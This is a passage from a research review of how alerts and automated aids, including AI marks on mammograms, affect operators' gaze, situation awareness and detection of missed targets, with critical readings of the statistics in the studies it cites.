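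In the first experiment, with 18 people, alerts did not significantly change the overall awareness score. The 12 students scored higher with alerts (p = 0.03) and the six soldiers did not. Barnett and Ross take this as a sign that alerts help novices, but it is weak evidence because the two groups' responses to alerts did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Novices also showed no benefit from alerts in the second experiment.

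The second experiment, with 26 people, had more kinds of unit, faster events and a picture with each alert. Participants scored 55.2% on awareness with alerts and 56.5% without. A rough 95% interval for the effect of alerts, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of three, so a large loss of awareness is unlikely on this task. Participants also rated their workload slightly lower with alerts (50.3) than without (55.0).

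The pace of events makes this result more persuasive. The busiest five minutes had 36 events, and each alert stayed on the screen for five seconds, so an alert was visible up to 60% of the time. If alerts took attention away from everything else, awareness should have suffered most then, but the effect of alerts did not depend on how busy the map was. However, the alerts appeared on the same map that the questions were about, and participants had no video to watch. An alert that draws an operator's eyes from a map to a video window could do more harm.

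### Cues that appear only after a missed look

A newer experiment was designed to avoid alerting people to things they were already looking at. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, put 25 students, most with military training, in charge of a simulated convoy and three drones. The station had a large map display and three other screens. An eye tracker followed participants' gaze on the map display. If they had not looked at an important change within three seconds, the software showed a message, a colour change or a blinking red box.

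Participants scored higher with the cues than without them (p = 0.013) on a measure that combined the convoy's remaining health, mission time and reports of late air strikes. The improvement was clear in people who had the cues in their second session, but those who had them first did about equally well in both sessions. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues help more after some experience, but ordinary practice would produce the same pattern. If everyone does better the second time, practice adds to the benefit of the cues for people who had them second and cancels it for those who had them first.

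Only two of the 16 gaze comparisons reached significance. With cues, participants spent less time looking at the bar showing the convoy's health, a median of 13.2 seconds compared with 19.0 without them. Time spent looking at the timeline, the messages and the communication status did not change significantly, and the comparison did not include the map area. Jei and colleagues point out that the convoy lost health faster without the cues, which gave people more reason to check the bar. Participants with cues may therefore have spent less time looking at it because they were doing better.

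Most participants (88%) said they had not noticed the cues, which makes it hard to say how the cues helped. This result also fits poorly with the idea that a conspicuous alert captures attention. The researchers did not test what participants knew about the rest of the mission.

No published experiment appears to have varied a target alert on live video while recording gaze on both the video and a map. The 2005 drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues recorded gaze on both, but its alert signalled system failures, not targets. Wu and Feit varied a highlight and tested awareness, but their participants monitored icons rather than live video.

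| Study | Participants | Display | Alert | Identification | Orientation | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is more information better?* | 30 former infantry soldiers | Aerial video, with or without ground video | None | Better with both videos | Better in one scenario, no worse in the other | Participants used both videos |
| *Changes in operators’ attention allocation patterns due to the presence of alerts* | 40 soldiers with combat experience | Ground and aerial video | Yellow rectangle at three levels of reliability, or none | No result in the abstract | No result in the abstract | No result in the abstract |
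| *Identification and orientation patterns relative to the type of information provided* | Ground operators | Ground views, with or without an aerial view | Varying accuracy | No separate alert effect given | Alerts helped more with ground views alone | Recorded but not presented |
| Carretta and colleagues, cueing experiment | 18 Air Force base employees | One, two or four simulated videos | Magenta corners, high or low accuracy, or none | No effect of cues | Not measured | Not measured |
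| Porat and colleagues, route monitoring | 5 experienced operators | Drone health data and map | Route-deviation alert | Not measured | Deviations noticed in 5 seconds instead of 3 minutes | Not measured |
| Porat and colleagues, vehicle tracking | 10 experienced operators | One or two videos and a map | None | Not measured; longer target lock with two drones | Not measured | Not measured; operators rarely used the map |
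| Barnett and Ross | 18 and 26 soldiers and students | Battle map | Tone and text, later with a picture, or none | Not measured | Not measured separately; overall awareness unchanged | Not measured |
| Jei and colleagues | 25 students, mostly with military training | Map display and three other screens | Cues after a missed change, or none | Not measured | Not measured | Less time on the convoy's health bar; no clear change in three other areas |

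## How missed targets and false alarms change where operators look

Most real alerts are sometimes wrong, and these errors, rather than alerts themselves, might be why operators pay less attention elsewhere. If so, better software would eventually remove the trade-off.

### Alerts for rare targets

Suppose software checks 1,000 intervals of video, 20 of which contain a target. It detects 95% of the targets and gives false alarms in 5% of the empty intervals. It performs much better than the software in the opening example, but 49 of its 68 alerts are still false. The designer could raise the alert threshold, which might lower the hit rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 1%.

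| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 16 |
| False alerts | 49 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 28% | 62% |
| Targets without an alert | 1 | 4 |
| Intervals without an alert | 932 | 974 |

The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on how common targets are:

Share true = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Here b is the share of intervals that contain a target, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If half of the intervals contained a target, 95% of the lenient alerts would be true instead of 28%. Experimenters often make targets common to collect enough data, so the alerts their participants see are more likely to be true than those many operators would see at work.

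With the lenient threshold, the operator can safely look away from the video between alerts, because only one target in 20 appears without an alert. However, the alerts interrupt the operator 68 times, and 49 of them are false alarms. If each interval lasts 15 seconds, the whole period is just over four hours and an alert comes every three or four minutes. At six seconds each, the alerts take up less than 3% of the operator's time. A bigger danger is that the operator will stop complying with the alerts, since most of them are false.

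The strict threshold gives only about 26 alerts, and they are easier to believe. But to find the other four targets, the operator has to search the video during the 974 intervals without an alert, which is almost as much work as searching without an alert system. This leaves little extra time for the map, but an operator who skips the search will probably miss most of the four targets.

It is hard to say which of these an operator would do. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people check the raw information more often when the automation is less trustworthy. Misses seemed to affect checking more than false alarms did, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the example, however, silence is correct 99.9% of the time with the lenient threshold and 99.6% with the strict one. Operators who judge by how often silence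 is correct would barely notice the difference, and might stop checking in both cases. Experiments with a missed event every few minutes may therefore overstate how often operators with a miss-prone alert would check the raw information when targets are rare.

### Gauges with an alarm that missed some failures

In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tracked the gaze of 65 engineering students in a simple flight simulation. The students had three equally important tasks: keeping a drifting cursor centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks and watching four engine gauges. In each of three ten-minute blocks, 16 failures shifted the pointer on a gauge, and students had ten seconds to press the right key for each.

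One group of 13 students had no alarm. Four other groups of 13 had a red signal above the gauges that did not show which gauge had failed. The signal never gave a false alarm, but it missed five, four, two or one of the 16 failures in each block, depending on the group. The researchers told these four groups that the alarm was imperfect, but not how imperfect.

| Alarm reliability | Unannounced failures detected | All failures detected | Share of viewing time on the gauges | Tracking error, first and last block |
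|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 73.2% | Rose over the three blocks | 132, 125 |
| 68.75% | 74.9% | 90.7% | Rose, much as with no alarm | 118, 127 |
| 75% | 70.5% | 92.5% | Steady, but higher than with the two best alarms | 136, 127 |
| 87.5% | 57.7% | 93.3% | Low and steady | 145, 128 |
| 93.75% | 51.3% | 95.8% | Low and steady | 138, 130 |

Students with the two best alarms looked at the gauges least and at the tracking task most. In the group with the least reliable alarm, the share of viewing time spent on the gauges rose as it did in the group without an alarm, and the share spent on the tracking task fell more steeply than in any other group. Their alarm announced 11 of every 16 failures, but it did not reduce how much they looked at the gauges. Student drone pilots whom Wickens and colleagues gave a miss-prone alert had also gone back to watching their gauges.

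*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), a longer account of the same experiment, separates the periods when the alarm was showing from those when it was silent. Students made the extra looks at the gauges only while the alarm was silent, which fits Meyer's theory that misses reduce reliance. Compliance stayed high. The published percentages imply that students responded to about 98% or more of the announced failures, whichever alarm they had.

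Detection of unannounced failures fell from 75% with the least reliable alarm to 51% with the most reliable one, but the differences between the groups were not significant. That result is only weak evidence that reliability made no difference. The most reliable alarm missed only three failures per student in half an hour, so the 51% represents 20 of 39 failures across the whole group. The statistical test also did not account for the order of the groups, so it was poorly suited to finding a steady decline. Students with the two least reliable alarms caught unannounced failures about as often as students without an alarm caught failures, so they seem to have kept watching for themselves.

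Although the good alarms freed attention, students with an alarm did no better at tracking or managing fuel than students without one. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the tracking task was so demanding that everyone was already doing their best.

They also attribute the rise in the least reliable group's tracking error, from 118 to 127, to watching the gauges more. The gaze data are consistent with this. But this group began with the lowest error, and a small group that starts unusually well by chance tends to move back towards the average. By the last block, all five groups tracked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that a poor alarm is worse than none.

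### The 70% estimate

Onnasch and colleagues chose their two weakest alarms with a 2007 estimate by Wickens and Dixon in mind. Wickens and Dixon had pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an automated aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. According to *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), they scored 35 comparisons between aided and unaided work. A comparison usually scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability, and the line crossed zero at 70%. Rein and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as 63% to 77%, while Onnasch and colleagues give it as 65% to 75%.

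These scores depend on sample size as well as on how much the aid helped, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was:

d = 7.11R − 4.64

R is reliability as a proportion, and d is the difference between aided and unaided performance, measured in standard deviations. The line crosses zero at a reliability of 65%, close to the earlier estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group, and both studies used very similar simulated flying tasks. Without them, the line would have no crossing point to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning for people who have to fly and monitor at once, but not a general law.

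Another problem is that the measure of reliability counts correct silences. In the rare-target example, the lenient alert is 95% reliable by this measure, although 72% of its alerts are false. Software that never gave an alert would be 98% reliable. Rein and colleagues encountered this problem when they assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of correct silences, and below it when they counted none.

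Equally reliable alerts can also have very different effects. One of the studies with negative effects compared two alerts that were both 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone alert signalled every real event but also 80% of the harmless ones, and people did more than two standard deviations worse with it on both measures. The miss-prone alert signalled only 20% of real events, and people did one standard deviation worse with it on one measure and slightly better on the other.

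The share of alerts that were true did not predict the benefit either. In a visual search study in the same analysis, fewer than one in four alerts was true, but people still performed at least one standard deviation better with the alerts than without them. They had no other task to neglect while they checked false alerts.

### When more false alerts went with better work

The best alert threshold depends partly on which error does more damage. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, tested two thresholds on student pilots who kept a cursor centred while watching a traffic display in the corner of the screen. Alerts warned of conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within three miles, and some also showed how likely a conflict was. For 12 pilots, the standard alert missed ten conflicts and gave ten false alarms among 80 aircraft. For another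 12, it missed four and gave 16 false alarms.

The pilots who received more false alarms had 11% lower tracking error and were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), although the software itself had barely improved. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better tracking to pilots relying more on the alert's silence. This is plausible, but they report no results for viewing time, which they list among their measures. They also cannot fully explain the large gain in detecting conflicts.

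The tracking result is also borderline. The reported p-value is 0.05, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.09 for a comparison of two groups. The pilots with more false alarms also tended to track slightly worse when the alerts were spoken than when they were visual, which suggests that frequent sounds were starting to interrupt their work.

About 70% of the alerts at the lower threshold were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit where conflicts are much rarer. In the rare-target example, 28% of alerts are true, which is well outside the range they tested. Even in the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, where most alerts were true, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert still had to watch their gauges.

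#### False marks in a search for tanks

A larger experiment found that false alarms did more harm than misses. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, analysed results from 140 people who searched pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank. Icons marked the tanks with reliability from 25% to 100%. The errors were unmarked tanks for some participants and houses marked as tanks for the rest.

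When some tanks lacked icons, people searched for longer but were no less accurate than they were without icons, even when most tanks were unmarked. When houses had icons, people searched for less time, missed more tanks and clicked on more houses. Every tank in those pictures had an icon, so they could have found them all by checking each icon carefully. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the participants gave up.

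Part of the difference may come from the study's design. Each set of pictures had a fixed total of tanks and marked houses, so sets with more false marks had fewer tanks, and people may search less when there is less to find. The participants also had nothing to do except search. Extra searching protected their accuracy, but a drone operator who spends longer on the video because an alert misses targets has less time for the map.

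Monfort and colleagues conclude that no single level of reliability is enough for every task. For example, false marks were more harmful when the targets were far away, because people could not easily check the icon against the object. People rated their trust in the icons about the same whether the errors were missed targets or false marks, so asking operators which alert they trust would be a poor way to choose a threshold.

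### Target recognition for a tank gunner

The US Army Research Laboratory's experiments on aided target recognition included an aid that made no mistakes, so they can show whether the trade-off persists without errors. In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* (Chen, 2009), 20 students each acted as a tank gunner who also operated a ground robot and answered spoken questions. As the tank moved along its route, the students had to engage ten armed enemy soldiers and report ten unarmed civilians. A belt of eight vibrating units around the waist, sometimes together with an icon on the screen, signalled the direction of each enemy soldier but never that of a civilian.

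The cues helped with almost everything else. Students found more enemy soldiers and more targets while driving the robot, answered more questions correctly and rated their workload lower. But they reported only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% without the cues. Chen used these civilian reports to measure how much attention students gave the gunner's view, and did not record gaze. By that measure, the cues allowed students to ignore the view until the belt vibrated.

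Students reported the fewest civilians when they had the belt without the icon. The belt's vibration adds nothing to the screen, so the drop in reports probably came more from students relying on the alerts than from a bright symbol capturing their attention. Some of the drop could also have come from the time they spent engaging the extra enemy soldiers.

In a second experiment, reported in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) gave 24 other students the same cues, but with errors. The false-alarm-prone aid signalled all ten enemy soldiers and gave eight false alarms. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but signalled only two of the ten soldiers. Both count as 60% reliable, although the miss-prone aid gave very little help in finding soldiers.

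In the two robot tasks common to both experiments, students reported 38% of the civilians with the false-alarm-prone aid and 44% with the miss-prone aid. Together with the earlier 28% for the perfect aid and 45% for no aid, this suggests that people see more of what an aid does not cover when they can rely on it less. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different people and the difference between the two imperfect aids could be due to chance.

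#### Who suffered from which error

The harm from each type of error depended on attentional control, which the students rated in a questionnaire. Those with low scores found more enemy soldiers with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one. They seem to have followed whichever aid they had, and the false-alarm-prone aid signalled every soldier while the miss-prone one signalled only two in ten. Students with high scores found about as many soldiers with either aid. They apparently ignored some of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts and kept searching for themselves when the miss-prone aid was silent.

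The robot task followed a similar pattern. Students with low scores found more targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, and those with high scores found more with the miss-prone aid. Checking the gunner's view did not seem to worsen the high scorers' performance on the robot task.

These differences might explain why earlier experiments disagreed about which error is worse, since a group's average would depend on who was in it. But dividing 24 students by aid and by questionnaire score leaves only about six in each subgroup. Chen and Terrence also report a similar interaction for civilians as significant, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid. A designer should expect different operators to react differently to the same errors, but these results are too uncertain to justify using an operator's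 questionnaire score to choose a threshold.

### The dilemma of reliability

Operators have good reason to stop checking the raw picture when an alert almost never misses, so they are least prepared for the few events it misses. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Onnasch and colleagues summarise, people monitored aircraft displays with an alarm that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable the alarm, the less they watched for failures themselves. With a highly reliable alarm, they caught fewer of the failures it missed and responded to them more slowly. Practice over three sessions of about 100 minutes each did not help.

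A less reliable alert keeps people checking, but this uses up the attention the alert was meant to save. In the gauge experiment, the least reliable alarm helped students detect far more failures than those without an alarm, but it freed no attention for other work.

A more reliable alert is usually still better for the events it covers. In the gauge experiment, students missed an average of about two of the 48 failures with the best alarm, four or five with the worst and 13 with none. Students with the best alarm missed half of the failures it did not announce, but there were so few of these that this group still did best overall.

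This calculation does not apply to events that the software was never designed to detect. The Army aid signalled enemy soldiers with perfect accuracy, but students using it still reported fewer civilians. Similarly, a near-perfect vehicle alert at a drone workstation could make the operator less likely to notice a person on foot in the same video. A poor vehicle alert would give the operator more reason to keep searching the video, which would leave less time for the map.

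## Whether looking at less means knowing less

An operator who spends less time looking at the map does not necessarily know less about it. Much of the case against alerts depends on the assumption that they do, because many experiments recorded only gaze, which is easier to record than knowledge. Wu and Feit recorded both. They found that highlights reduced exploration of the display, but they found no reliable drop in awareness. Either looking less did little harm to awareness, or their freeze probes were too insensitive to detect the harm.

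### Predicting awareness from eye movements

Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010) used eye movements to predict when a person supervising five drones would lose track of them. They judged awareness by whether the operator acted in time to keep a drone from hitting a hazard. According to *HRI-SA* (Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues, 2026), the 2010 study's statistical model combined gaze measures with records of the operator's actions in a secondary task. It caught 84% of the failures, but only half of its warnings were right.

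Gaze evidently gives some sign of what an operator is neglecting. But whether an operator acts in time is a measure of performance rather than knowledge, because an operator may know that a drone is heading for a hazard and be too busy with another drone to respond. The researchers also tested the model partly on people whose other data they had used to build it, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

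Two of the same researchers later studied how people recover from an interruption. In Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton's *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, participants steered several drones around hazards, and some had to do an extra task whenever a drone reached its target. Certain fixation patterns marked the periods when participants were regaining situation awareness after an interruption.

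Senaratne and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembled the workstation with a drone and a ground robot. Thirty people supervised simulated search-and-rescue robots, one in a tunnel and two in a cave, using a live map and camera views. The robots sent pictures of possible signs of casualties, such as helmets and phones, and the operator had to open a separate window to check them. The researchers counted a delay in awareness when an object went unchecked for more than 30 seconds. Using gaze alone, their best model caught 89% of the delays, and 57% of its warnings were right. A much simpler rule, which warned whenever any object was unchecked, caught every delay, and 42% of its warnings were right.

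The 89% figure may be a mistake. The published results are identical to two decimal places, including the standard deviations, for a model that also used information about the task, so one of the two entries is almost certainly a copying error. The next-best model based on gaze alone caught 70% of the delays, and 59% of its warnings were right.

The measure has a deeper problem, which is that operators could see only one window at a time, so anyone who stayed on the map could not begin checking an object. Looking at the map therefore predicted a delay almost by definition. An operator who knew that an object was waiting, but was steering a robot through a narrow passage, would have counted as unaware of it.

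### Gaze scores against freeze probes

De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, argue that gaze is a better measure of awareness than a freeze probe. Their participants were the 86 students who had repeated Senders's six-dial task. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew on paper where each pointer had been.

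Each student received three scores. The performance score was the share of crossings for which the student pressed a key within half a second. The gaze score was the share for which the student looked at the correct dial within half a second. The freeze-probe score was the share of pointers the student drew on the correct side of the threshold, where guessing would be right half the time.

The gaze score correlated with performance at 0.78, and the freeze-probe score at only 0.20. The gaze score was always likely to predict performance better because it was taken during the task and covered the moments when the students had to respond. To see a dial's pointer cross, a student mostly just has to be looking at the dial. The freeze probe was taken after the task and concerned the end of each video.

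The comparison also used performance as the standard for both measures. A direct test of whether looking produces knowledge would compare gaze with the answers. De Winter and colleagues report such a comparison for two other questions, which asked students to name the dial that had crossed last and the one they would respond to next. Students who had looked at more of the crossings did no better on either question.

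An earlier study of air traffic control by Moore and Gugerty, which de Winter and colleagues set out to extend, gives stronger support for the link. Controllers who spent more of their time looking at the aircraft that mattered scored higher on both performance and freeze probes. De Winter and colleagues also note that the meaning of gaze depends on the situation. Frequent eye movements while driving may be a sign of awareness in a street full of hazards but of distraction in an empty one, and dwell share alone cannot distinguish awareness from distraction.

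### Disordered scanning and narrow scanning

The order in which people look at things may matter as well as how much they look at. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Developing Eye Movement-based Situation Awareness Measurement in Multi-Module Operation*, analysed 46 recordings of people diagnosing accidents in one or two simulated reactors. They calculated scan entropy, a measure of how unpredictable gaze shifts are, separately for shifts within a reactor's display and shifts between the two reactors. Higher entropy went with lower scores on an awareness questionnaire, with correlations of −0.40 within a reactor and −0.34 between reactors. Together, the two explained 28% of the variation in awareness.

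The result for shifts between reactors is mostly an artefact. This measure is always zero for people supervising one reactor, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between supervising one reactor and supervising two. Among the recordings with two reactors, the correlation was only −0.09. The result for shifts within a reactor held up in both conditions. But each person did two runs with one reactor and two with both, so as few as 13 people may have produced the 46 recordings. Treating the recordings as independent therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

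Scanning can be narrow without being disordered. An operator who only looks back and forth between two gauges, for example, has perfectly predictable eye movements. Kim and Kim's result on disordered scanning therefore gives no reason to expect that an alert harms awareness by narrowing the scan. Confusion may also cause erratic scanning, rather than result from it.

*Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting* (Argyle, Gourley and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing an alert. In its experiment, 18 professional weather forecasters viewed four maps of a developing storm. In half the trials, software could outline areas at risk of flash flooding on one of the maps. The outlines led forecasters to look at that map more often, but their average freeze-probe score was 0.34 with the outlines and 0.33 without. A rough 95% interval for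 the difference runs from 0.04 lower with the outlines to 0.06 higher.

In the same data, forecasters who looked longer at a map of how unusual the rainfall was scored higher on awareness, by about 0.06 for every extra 30 seconds. The outlines were on a different map, though, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049) after Argyle and colleagues had chosen this measure from many candidates. The forecasters could also ignore the outlines, which appeared only at certain moments, and their shifts of gaze between maps hardly changed.

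### Looking without noticing, and knowing without looking

Gaze and knowledge can come apart in both directions. De Winter and colleagues compared looks with key presses at each of more than 52,000 crossings:

| | Looked at the dial | Did not look at the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the key | 20,839 (60.8%) | 5,208 (28.4%) |
| Did not press | 13,445 (39.2%) | 13,135 (71.6%) |

The students failed to respond to almost four in ten of the crossings they looked at, and they responded to more than a quarter of those they didn't look at. Both figures are probably too high. A look could count even if it ended just before the pointer crossed. The students also used the same key for all six dials, and crossings came about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could easily count as a response to another.

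Other evidence confirms that people can look at something without noticing it, and can notice something without looking directly at it. Drivers sometimes collide with something they have looked straight at. Radiologists sometimes look at the affected area without recognising the disease, an error that *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* distinguishes from not looking there at all. Conversely, the students in Eisma, Bakay and de Winter's study relied partly on peripheral vision to detect crossings.

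Operators can also remember what they saw earlier. How long that knowledge lasts depends on how often the thing changes. Suppose an operator looks at an icon at regular intervals and it changes at random moments. If x is the time between looks divided by the average time between changes, the operator's knowledge of the icon is out of date for this share of the time:

Share out of date = 1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ) ÷ x

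| Average time between changes | One look every 20 seconds | One look every 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 seconds | 37% | 57% |

An operator who looks at a slow-moving icon half as often knows almost as much about it on average. With a fast-moving icon, the same reduction leaves the operator wrong more often than right. The calculation assumes that people take in what they look at and never forget it, so actual error rates would be higher.

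The average does not show that the operator takes longer to notice when the slow-moving icon changes, 20 seconds on average instead of 10. That change may be the ground robot driving into a blocked street. A narrower scan can therefore leave an operator's general knowledge of the map nearly intact while doubling the time it takes to notice trouble there.

People are poor judges of where they have looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes earlier research in which people examined a scene for three seconds and then could do no better than guess where they had looked. An operator who feels they have looked at the map enough may therefore be wrong.

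### How a freeze probe can miss a loss

If gaze is an uncertain guide to what operators know, researchers can ask them instead. A finding that awareness did not change is reliable only if the questions could have detected a change.

Most experiments ask each person few questions. Suppose alerts reduce the share of questions that people can answer from 60% to 50%, and an experimenter asks 20 people ten questions each with alerts and ten without. Chance variation in the answers gives the average difference a standard error of about five percentage points, so the experiment has only about an even chance of finding a significant result. With 40 questions per person in each condition, it would almost always find one. This assumes that alerts affect everyone equally, and if they don't, a significant result is less likely.

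The dial experiment had the same weakness. Students' freeze-probe scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points, but chance alone would have produced about 7.6 points over 42 answers if every student had known the same amount. Roughly four-fifths of the variance was therefore chance, so the scores could not be expected to correlate much above 0.46 with any other measure. This partly explains why they did poorly compared with gaze. In a driving study by Gugerty that de Winter and colleagues cite, 190 people each did at least 84 trials, and freeze-probe scores correlated with performance at 0.44.

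Questions can also be too hard to show whether an alert reduces what people know. The students averaged 57.7%, and guessing would have given them 50%. Even if an alert had made them lose everything they knew about the dials, their average would have fallen by only about eight points. An experimenter who saw no change might conclude that the alert was harmless, when the students had known almost nothing about the dials to begin with.

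Part of the difficulty is that freeze probes test what people can recall with the display hidden. Gugerty found that people forgot the positions of cars within the 14 seconds it took them to answer, although Endsley, who developed the technique, found only minor effects from delays and interruptions. Memory also differs between people for reasons unrelated to the display. In a study of 89 people, Durso and colleagues found that adding freeze probes to ordinary cognitive tests did not improve the prediction of performance in air traffic control.

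People also don't try to remember what they can look up. De Winter and colleagues describe a planning experiment in which teams communicated by voice alone, with video or through a data link. Teams scored lower on freeze probes when they used the richer media, which held the information for them. If these scores were the only guide, the teams should be given nothing but voice. So freeze-probe scores can also fall because of a loss that makes little difference while the display is working.

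Finally, the probes may change the behaviour they measure. Participants who expect questions about the map have a reason to keep studying it that operators at work lack. Endsley considers this expectation an advantage of the method because it helps people recall what they have seen, but it could also mean that alerts reduce awareness less in the laboratory than at work.

### Mammograms with and without marks

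Studies of medical images avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know from biopsies and follow-up where the disease is. They can check directly whether a reader who looked at less of the image missed any disease.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists read with and without software that marked suspicious areas and scored each from 1 to 100.

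| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

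The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area uses the readers' full range of ratings, so it can improve clearly even though neither of the two percentages below it changed significantly.

With AI, the radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast and judged it more accurately. Without it, they looked at only 11% of the breast (counting everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation) and still found more than four-fifths of the cancers. The area people look at directly is a poor measure of how much of an image they have taken in.

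With the marks, the radiologists did not look at the lesion any sooner, but they looked at it for longer, which suggests that the software helped them judge what they saw more than find it. In RSNA's press release on the study, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that high scores prompted a second, more careful look, while low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them move on.

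The timing of the marks may also have limited the harm, because the radiologists had already searched on their own before the software narrowed their focus. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, they covered more of the breast before they switched the marks on and then concentrated on the marked areas.

Average detection can improve even when readers get much worse at finding the cancers that the software misses. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers, and the marks raise detection of those from 82% to 92%. If detection of the unmarked cancers falls from 82% to 50%, overall detection still rises from 82% to about 88%. That would look much like the result that Gommers and colleagues report.

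### Targets that the software failed to mark

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) looked for this loss in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*. In two experiments, 47 people with no medical training searched for a target in a noisy image. For some, a simulated aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless shapes. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. People with marks did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed the same kind of target.

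In the second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify objects rather than find them. They brought no benefit and did not significantly harm detection of unmarked targets. People with the marks looked at less of the image in both experiments, but detection of unmarked targets clearly fell only in the first. A smaller search area therefore does not by itself show whether people missed more.

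Experienced readers can suffer the same loss. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

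Readers' fixation rate on those cases was only about 6% lower with the tool (0.44 per second, compared with 0.47 without it), but their detection rate fell by nearly half. Much of the loss may have come from how they judged what they saw. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place. They had found the mass and looked at it, so a record of where they looked would not have revealed the error.

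Some of the fall from 71% to 39% may have occurred because the readers recalled fewer women in general in the second round, not because the absence of a mark misled them. Recalling fewer women would make them miss more cancers but also raise fewer false alarms, and they did correctly clear 39% of the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21%. Everyone used the tool in the second round, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

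The tool also missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, probably far more misses than readers would see in practice. These misses made the loss easier to measure and, if anything, gave the readers more reason to distrust the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* also reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

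A small study of chest X-rays found that radiologists looked at more of the lungs when suspected lesions were marked. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions and, at least two weeks later, without them. On images with correct boxes, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they took 4.9 seconds longer to read the image and covered an extra 10.5 percentage points of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain some of the extra time and coverage.

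Wider coverage did not keep all three radiologists from missing more lesions when the software's boxes were on. On 12 images, the software had left a lesion unmarked and drawn no other box. One radiologist found two of these lesions with the boxes on and eight without, while the other two found slightly more with the boxes on. The first radiologist had followed the software on about 95% of all images, more than either colleague, and had also covered more of the correctly marked images with the boxes on. Three readers and 12 images are too few for a firm result, but the pattern fits the evidence from the mammograms that what people conclude from a missing mark can matter more than how much they look at.

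### When a narrower search is an economy

Looking at less is an economy when what matters lies inside the marked places, and a loss when it lies outside them. The balance depends on how many targets the software marks. If m is the share of targets it marks, g is the gain in detecting those and l is the loss in detecting the rest, the overall change is:

Change in detection = m × g − (1 − m) × l

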